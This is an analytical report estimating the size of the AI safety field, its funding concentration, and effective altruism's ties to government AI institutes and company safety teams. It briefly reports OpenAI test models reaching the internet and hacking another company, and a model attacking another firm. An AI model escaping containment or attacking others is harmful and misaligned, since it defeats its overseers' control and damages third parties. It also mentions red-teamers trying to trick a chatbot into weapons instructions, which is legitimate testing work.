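McAleese published his first count in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes research on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed AI safety organisations and made low, middle and high estimates of the number of full-time researchers at each. He relied most on web pages that list an organisation's researchers, then on people who worked there, publications and forum posts, and LinkedIn. To find people outside these organisations, he checked everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. This added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. His total was about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as governance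 and policy.

Readers soon disputed the non-technical figure. One calculated that it should be about 55 instead of 93, or about two-fifths lower, because several institutes on the list worked mostly on other subjects. McAleese removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers and reduced his figure for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, from 10 to 4. He also raised his technical figures for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each.

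In 2025 he found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also shared its data on organisations. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). His technical list had 68 active organisations with 620 FTEs, and his non-technical list had 45 organisations with 489. He rounded the FTE totals to 600 and 500.

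The lists show that the field had spread beyond small non-profits. The British, American and European Union government bodies listed had about 135 FTEs, or 12% of the total. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had about 110, or 10%. The other 78% worked mainly in non-profits, universities and smaller companies.

### How fast the field has grown

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, compounded. But the curve McAleese fitted to his technical data rises by only 21% a year.

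Much of the gap comes from non-technical work, which his curve leaves out. The non-technical count rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, while the technical count rose from 300 to 600, or 26% a year. The curve also shows average growth from 2010 to 2025, a much longer period than the three years between the counts.

McAleese had also changed how he estimated staff numbers in earlier years. His 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, and estimated growth at 28% a year. In 2025 he instead assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in his data from 2010 onwards. This makes the early field look too big and its later growth too slow. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that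 his estimate of about 50 was too high.

The two headcounts are also hard to compare, because the 2025 lists include organisations that already existed in 2022 but that he had not counted then. Adding up the 2025 staff of every listed organisation that existed by 2022 gives a different starting point:

| | Counted in 2022 | Counted in 2025 | Yearly growth | 2025 staff of organisations that existed by 2022 | Yearly growth from that base |
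|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | about 400 | 14% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 290 | 20% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | about 690 | 17% |

The last column is too low, because it leaves out any growth after 2022 in organisations that already existed then. The 40% figure is probably too high, because it counts organisations that McAleese missed as new. The real rate is probably between 17% and 40%. The numbers of people at each stage of involvement with CEA grew by 20–26% in 2025, within that range, so the headcounts can't show whether effective altruists' share of the field is rising or falling.

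### People the lists miss

Commenters on the 2025 count thought it left out dozens of organisations that do at least some AI safety work. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said McAleese had really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do the same work without using the name. The commenter also noted that several Chinese groups were missing, and estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed.

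Other readers were surprised by how few people McAleese had counted at the big AI companies. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, but his technical list included only 30. He explained that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from what they published. He accepted that many other employees might spend some of their time on safety.

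McAleese also overcounted in places. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, appears twice on his technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he listed for the centre worked on relevant topics. But McAleese's estimates for past years have tended to rise as he learns of groups he had overlooked. One reader inferred from this that the true number of technical staff in 2025 might be 50–100% higher than McAleese's count, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

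The missing people are probably less connected to effective altruism than those he found. He published both counts on the movement's forum, and the readers who corrected them would know its organisations best. It is easier to overlook a university researcher who studies how to stop people misusing chatbots but has never used the phrase "AI safety". If the missing people are less connected to the movement, any estimate of effective altruists' share of the field based on his lists is likely to be too high.

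Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) makes a rough estimate for the AI companies alone, and suggests that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The 2025 total is certainly out of date for non-profits. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, doubled its staff in six months and plans to double it again in the next six. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026. By one estimate, training fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, around twice McAleese's count of the whole field. However, some people attend more than one fellowship, and not all will find jobs in AI safety.

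### What a headcount leaves out

Calculating a meaningful share of effective altruists in AI safety requires using the same definition of AI safety work to count both them and the whole field. McAleese reports that about 450 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021, but he counted only 400 people in the entire field in 2022. Dividing the first number by the second gives an impossible share of 113%. The 450 probably included students, part-time workers and others whom a count of full-time staff would leave out.

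Even a perfect headcount would not show people's motives, how they came to the field or whether they would have come anyway. Suppose a government institute hires a career civil servant, a machine-learning researcher who wants to work in the public interest, and a former organiser of an effective altruism group. Each adds one FTE, and the total would be the same if all or none of them were effective altruists. To estimate the movement's counterfactual influence, a researcher would need to ask people about their careers or compare similar people who did and did not encounter effective altruism.

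### Who pays for the non-profit field

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

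Technical safety grants account for much of the early increase. They rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The team's biggest grantees include MATS and BlueDot, which recruit people directly into AI safety, and CEA and 80,000 Hours, which introduce people to effective altruism.

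Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient Giving with other funders. Manifund runs a public grants platform and appears in its own table. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and many are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
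| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Five smaller funders | 7 | 78 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient Giving's share falls between the two years even though its grants more than double. The percentages are rough. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports, because Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Using the lower figure would reduce Coefficient Giving's share only to 69%. Some money also appears in more than one row because funders give to one another.

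The expected fall depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. By 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. An earlier 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time. Public interest in AI had not yet produced much money from new donors.

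Even funders that look independent share some donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, previously the fund's only donor. The fund uses its own evaluators, so it can support projects that Coefficient Giving would reject, but both would lose money if Moskovitz stopped giving.

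Very little of this money now comes from a fund that belongs to an effective altruist organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of CEA, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024. It gave $1.2 million in 2025, or 0.2% of Manifund's total, and closed in August 2026. A smaller fund for AI safety replaced it. Effective altruism would seem to matter little to the field's finances if we counted only money given in the movement's name, but to pay for most of the non-profit work if we counted funders with roots in the movement.

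Manifund's table leaves out most money from governments and companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a pooled research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. AI Forge, an American government programme, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Company salaries may well be larger than any of these. If each of the 110 people whom McAleese counted at four big developers earned $1 million a year, the starting pay that MacAskill reports at some employers, their salaries would total $110 million a year. Coefficient Giving therefore dominates philanthropic spending on AI safety, but not total spending.

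### A wider field that still depends on one funder

Hiring by governments and companies can make the field as a whole less dependent on a funder without making non-profits any less so. In this invented example, one funder pays 70% of non-profit staff throughout:

| | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| People in companies and government | 100 | 600 |
| People in non-profits | 300 | 600 |
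| Non-profit staff on the main funder's money | 210 | 420 |
| Share of the whole field on that money | 53% | 35% |

The funder now supports a smaller share of the field but twice as many people. If it halved its grants, 210 people, or 35% of non-profit staff, would lose their funding.

The people the funder supports can also become more varied. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to help the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also encouraged staff at AI companies to start new projects. This funding brings in people from outside the usual recruiting routes, but also makes more organisations dependent on the same source of money.

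Organisations vary in how much they depend on a single funder. Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. By contrast, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund that AI companies support.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures accounted for a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognise that better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of that research in the meantime.

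Relying on a single funder can also leave gaps. Good Ventures chose not to fund some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff considered excellent. Some conservative policy groups might also be a poor fit for Good Ventures and may need money from donors whom conservative politicians trust, just as groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so a new donor who gives such a group $1 may allow it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

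Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors could find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It advises donors and wants more of them, so it has an interest in making the opportunities sound good. It also estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22–37% of that, far below the 72% in Manifund's figures for the following year. The estimates may cover different kinds of work, so they don't give a reliable trend.

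The field's budget also changes with Coefficient Giving's plans. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could grow later. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to give almost three times as much as in 2025. It had also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This helps grantees get money quickly, but it also lets a few people decide which projects go ahead.

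## Who founded and staffs the government AI institutes

Governments pay for their own AI institutes, so they depend much less on Coefficient Giving than the non-profits do. People with ties to effective altruism may still have helped found the institutes or set their priorities. In 2023 and 2024 journalists made such claims about London and Washington, and the backgrounds of a few officials became a political issue. Most of the available evidence comes from short official biographies and news stories about senior appointments, which show where people used to work but seldom how they became interested in AI or what they believe about it.

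### Britain's institute

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that mentioned existential risk from AI only briefly and treated it as serious but unlikely. Less than six months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was mentioning existential risk in speeches. He had also announced an international summit on AI safety and set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November 2023, the month of the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

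Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The claim is one sentence in a long article about the United States, and the article neither names nor counts the British researchers. Some evidence of a connection is that the British taskforce's first advisory board included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose links to effective altruism later caused a dispute in Washington. But the board also included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the movement was at most one of several routes onto the board.

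It is hard to tell how much effective altruists contributed to Sunak's change of emphasis. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and in May 2023 leading researchers and company heads signed a letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Such warnings could have persuaded Sunak without any contact with effective altruists. However, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the letter, had received $5.2 million in late 2022 from Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders.

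In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. His announcement, which the trade association ADS reprinted as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), made national security and protection from crime its founding principles. The new remit covers the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons and to carry out cyber-attacks, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. It also covers fraud and child sexual abuse. Effective altruists had worried about engineered pandemics for years, but fraud and child abuse are ordinary police concerns. Someone with no interest in existential risk could now want to work at the institute.

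The AI Security Institute names five of its leaders on its website and lists some of their earlier work. The details below come from a mid-2026 version of the page.

| Leader | Role | Earlier work that the institute mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Led the governance team at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director | Between them, led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford |
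| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur |

None of these entries mentions effective altruism, but a government biography has little reason to. A one-line summary could omit that someone ran an effective altruism group as a student or held a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded. A job at OpenAI doesn't show whether someone is an effective altruist either, since the company has employed both committed effective altruists and people who dislike the movement.

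The five leaders make up less than 5% of the staff. The institute describes its more than 100 technical staff only as having experience in industry, academic and nonprofit labs. A "nonprofit" lab could be one that depends on Coefficient Giving's grants or one that has never applied for any. The institute's policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community.

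*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, likewise described a staff of OpenAI and Google alumni. Its reporter watched four experts try to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, they tried a custom algorithm. The institute needs people with the technical skill to do this, and many people with that skill have worked at AI companies.

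Early recruits can keep much of their influence after they become a small share of the staff. Suppose that six of an institute's first ten researchers came from organisations with ties to the movement, and so did ten of the next 100. The share with such ties would drop from 60% to about 15% (16 / 110). If the first ten still chose the research projects and interviewed the applicants, their influence would fall more slowly than their share of the staff. Nobody appears to have published such figures for the British institute, so the claims that the movement dominated its early staff and that it no longer does are both untested.

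The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

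HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the spending on grounds of national security, resilience and business confidence. A Labour government was now funding an institute that a Conservative one had created, and it gave reasons that don't depend on longtermism. This is good evidence that the institute no longer needs the movement's arguments to keep its funding, but it doesn't show whether Britain would have set up such a body in 2023 without them.

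### Fellows in Washington

Under a 1970 law, American agencies and congressional offices can take on staff whose salaries a non-profit pays. Open Philanthropy used this route for its Technology Policy Fellowship, which offered training and full-time placements in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks, with an emphasis on AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort. The people who ran the fellowship then set up a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took it over.

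In October 2023 Politico reported that more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI in Washington. The three senators who led on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

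In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from bias, misinformation and other present harms, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Tim Stretton, of a group that monitors government, objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, thought the arrangement hid where the money came from.

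The people and organisations involved rejected most of this:

- Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies more than small ones.
- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices.
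- Moskovitz said that any profit from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy.
- Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that he made his own decisions and that senior aides supervised his fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said that the senator made independent decisions.

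The evidence on screening is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the fellowship valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. A programme like this can attract many effective altruists without testing anyone's beliefs, because people who already care about its subjects are more likely to hear of it and apply. It can also take on many people who just want a job in Congress. Politico counted fellows but did not survey them, so its article doesn't show how many belonged to either group.

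The programme seems to have brought people into government who stayed after their fellowships ended. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished by the time of writing had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to present the programme favourably. One fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mainly on a law about computer chips and science, and the committee later hired them permanently. Most fellows had a background in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

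It is less clear how much would have been different without them. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. A senator who could not have a Horizon fellow might have taken one of theirs. But Politico found that supporters and critics alike attributed the network's growth to Washington's shortage of technical staff, and some offices might otherwise have had nobody with technical expertise. Zwetsloot hoped that governments would one day have enough experts of their own to make such programmes unnecessary.

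The article's evidence about think tanks comes closer to showing influence on policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy by 2021, and the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, received more than $15 million in 2023. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to several members of a philanthropic network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, said it was not a RAND report, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that the plan was not yet final and that funders could not influence the organisation's findings.

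This case involves a specific proposal and a known audience, and the article could not show as much for most of the fellows. Politico also called Alstott "a well-known effective altruist", but did not quote him on this. The people it connected to the movement's network did not all want the same policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

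Raji and other critics had worried about corporate power and the neglect of civil rights. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation then retold the story as a report about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation, so effective altruists in Washington faced suspicion from people with very different politics.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of measurement scientists within the Department of Commerce. Within weeks, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for the institute's planned research grants. One possible recipient was RAND. The complaint was about fair procedure and would also have applied to a recipient with no connection to effective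 altruism.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to a senior post. They reportedly feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said managers had rushed his hiring, and the appointment supposedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

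VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST, or how many people had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied when it published the story.

Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to test whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which President Biden's executive order had asked the institute to do. He also thought the order's deadlines required quick hiring, which weakens the complaint about haste. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical dangers, so on his account some of the unease could have come from the institute's task, regardless of who led it.

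Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also launched a project to test advanced models independently of the companies that make them. The institute could have chosen him for this experience alone, so his appointment is weak evidence that it preferred effective altruists. The leadership team also included Mara Quintero Campbell, from the Commerce Department.

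Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the threats. Ars Technica found no public statement from a NIST employee considering leaving, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. If the threats were real, they suggest that many of the institute's new colleagues at NIST were well outside the movement and distrusted it.

### The American institute under Trump

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which left it vulnerable to the cuts his administration was threatening at NIST. Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts might end the institute. It survived, but the administration dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

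In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He lasted about four days. A department official thanked him and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while he was still completing the formalities, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

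The second account fits the politics of the time. That February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Critics had objected to Christiano's association with effective altruism, whereas the reported objection to Burns was his former employer and would have applied whatever he thought of the movement.

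Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had a more conventional government career. He had worked at the Office of Naval Research, led the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official said the post had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head (Axios, 2026, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Nothing in either man's published career points to effective altruism, though the same caution about short biographies applies.

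These changes were in CAISI's leadership, and its research staff may have changed much less. There is no public breakdown of where the researchers came from. Pay probably affects who applies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted people to come for "tours of duty". Lower pay might favour applicants who feel strongly about the risks, including effective altruists, but it might equally favour career officials who value a secure job.

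CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan bill would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He cited OpenAI's admission that week that one of its models had attacked another company. Such an incident gives politicians a reason, largely independent of any philosophical movement, to support testing.

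By November 2026 the administration had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre's budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

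People outside the centre who warn about AI also came under suspicion. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". That label covers anyone who talks about catastrophe, including people with no ties to effective altruism. It may also give officials who have such ties another reason not to mention them.

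### Institutes inside existing organisations

Japan and Singapore set up their institutes with less visible involvement from effective altruists. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body that already worked on cybersecurity and technical skills. Its first head, Akiko Murakami, had worked at IBM and the insurer Sompo Japan. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its institute in 2024.

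Both governments could draw on people who already worked on digital security or trustworthy software. This suggests that a country does not need a local effective altruist community to found an AI safety institute. It is weaker evidence that the institutes would exist without the movement, because both opened after Britain's summit had put AI safety on the international agenda.

One institute can also influence another without any staff moving between them. The New York Times profile described Britain's institute as becoming a model for other countries. Suppose a researcher with effective altruist ties in London designs a test for whether an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon, and an engineer in Tokyo adopts it because it works. The connection to the movement would appear in the test's history but not in the engineer's career.

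## Who works on safety at the AI companies

Several leaders of Britain's institute came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the safety teams at AI companies also affect who does this work in government. Anthropic has the most documented ties to effective altruism, mostly among its founders and senior staff. OpenAI had some in its early years and on its former board, and Google DeepMind has fewer on record. None of the three companies publishes how many of its safety staff are effective altruists, and no outsider seems to have counted them.

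### What companies call safety work

AI companies use the word "safety" for several kinds of work, and some of it has little to do with existential risk.

| Kind of work | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research on catastrophic risk | Study whether models might act against their makers' intentions, and how to prevent it | Interpretability research at Anthropic |
| Evaluation | Test new models for dangerous abilities and report the results | The safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major models |
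| Trust and safety | Stop people from misusing a product, and protect its users | Catching fraudsters, or helping users in mental distress |
| Security | Keep attackers out and keep test models in | Preventing a repeat of July 2026, when OpenAI's test models reached the internet and hacked another company |

Effective altruists mostly came to AI because they feared a catastrophe, which gives them more reason to choose the first two kinds of work. Banks and social media companies also have trust and safety teams, so someone who has spent ten years catching fraudsters can move to an AI company without having thought about human extinction.

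The business intelligence firm Glass.ai made a broad count of safety staff in 2026, after the companies declined to give a Bloomberg columnist figures. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

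McAleese had found only about 110 FTEs at four big developers a year earlier. He included Meta instead of xAI, and the companies kept growing, but much of the difference probably comes from definitions. He counted people working on existential risk. Glass.ai also included security staff, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. If both counts included the same 40 effective altruists, they would make up 36% of McAleese's total but only 11% of Glass.ai's.

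Ben West estimated that effective altruists make up less than 25% of trust and safety teams but more than 80% of the people on his least glamorous projects. This is still the closest available figure for effective altruists inside the companies, but it is an impression, and he did not say whom he counted as an effective altruist. He used to help run CEA, so he may recognise effective altruists more readily than his colleagues do. Percentages for small projects are also unstable, since one person joining or leaving the movement in a team of five changes the share by 20 percentage points.

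West's estimate of "less than 25%" could mean 24% or 1%. Even 10% would be high, because effective altruists are a tiny part of the population these companies hire from. The estimate also doesn't cover the researchers who study catastrophic risk at these companies, and the share of effective altruists among them could be much higher.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety team began at OpenAI. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 because he thought it had become too commercial, and co-founded Anthropic to focus more on safety. A reader of the effective altruism forum was later surprised that almost all of OpenAI's safety team seemed to have gone to Anthropic.

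Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both had ties to the movement, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. The company's personal ties to the movement are closer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is married to Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer also has ties to this network, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

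Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but his public commitments and personal connections place him at least close to it. He has pledged to give at least 10% of his income to effective charities through Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and Toby Ord founded. His co-founder Jack Clark has made the same pledge, as has Amanda Askell, who leads the work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

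These examples are all senior people, and it is harder to tell how common such ties are among other staff. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Three of them were recruiters, so Anthropic evidently considered the conference a good place to find staff. Those who registered amounted to about 0.5% of the 5,567 Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn that July. Many effective altruists skip any given conference, so their true share of the workforce is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

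Some critics think the ties go much deeper. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) claims that Anthropic's newly rich employees include "a bunch" who are outright effective altruists, are "hiding in plain sight" or are at least curious about the ideas. Nobody could measure this group, because it includes people who claim the label, people who avoid it and people who are only curious.

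A few people can still have a lot of influence. One author wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for Claude. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith joined the company to help design Claude's character and constitution. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led its research on the beliefs behind its choice of causes (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). If a movement supplied two of the people who write a widely used model's values, it could influence that model far more than its share of the company's staff would suggest.

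Anthropic's size makes it harder for its founding group to pass on its outlook. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at the company. Anthropic replied that this figure "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks, because it spreads safety work across all its main teams. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with putting considerable effort into its safety culture, especially among technical staff. But he has also met employees who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at operations than their rivals. His evidence comes from conversations, but it fits what one would expect of a company that has hired thousands of people in a few years.

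Anthropic's relations with the wider safety movement had also worsened by the time it went public in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement that helped create it. Founders who distance themselves from effective altruism may also make employees less willing to mention their own ties to it.

### OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015. According to Mint, Musk and Altman warned that Google's ownership of DeepMind put AI under dangerous corporate control. OpenAI's early safety researchers included Amodei and Paul Christiano, and some of its safety staff had ties to effective altruism. In 2017, a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known funder, gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Many of these people had left by the end of 2021.

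In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. It dissolved the team within a year. Both leaders left, and Leike went to Anthropic. A count of OpenAI's safety staff can therefore be out of date within a year.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and the dispute over his leadership also affected who wanted to work there. Two of the directors behind the decision had documented links to effective altruism: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within days. This shows how little support the directors had inside the company. It is weaker evidence of what employees thought of effective altruism, because many also had valuable shares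 to protect.

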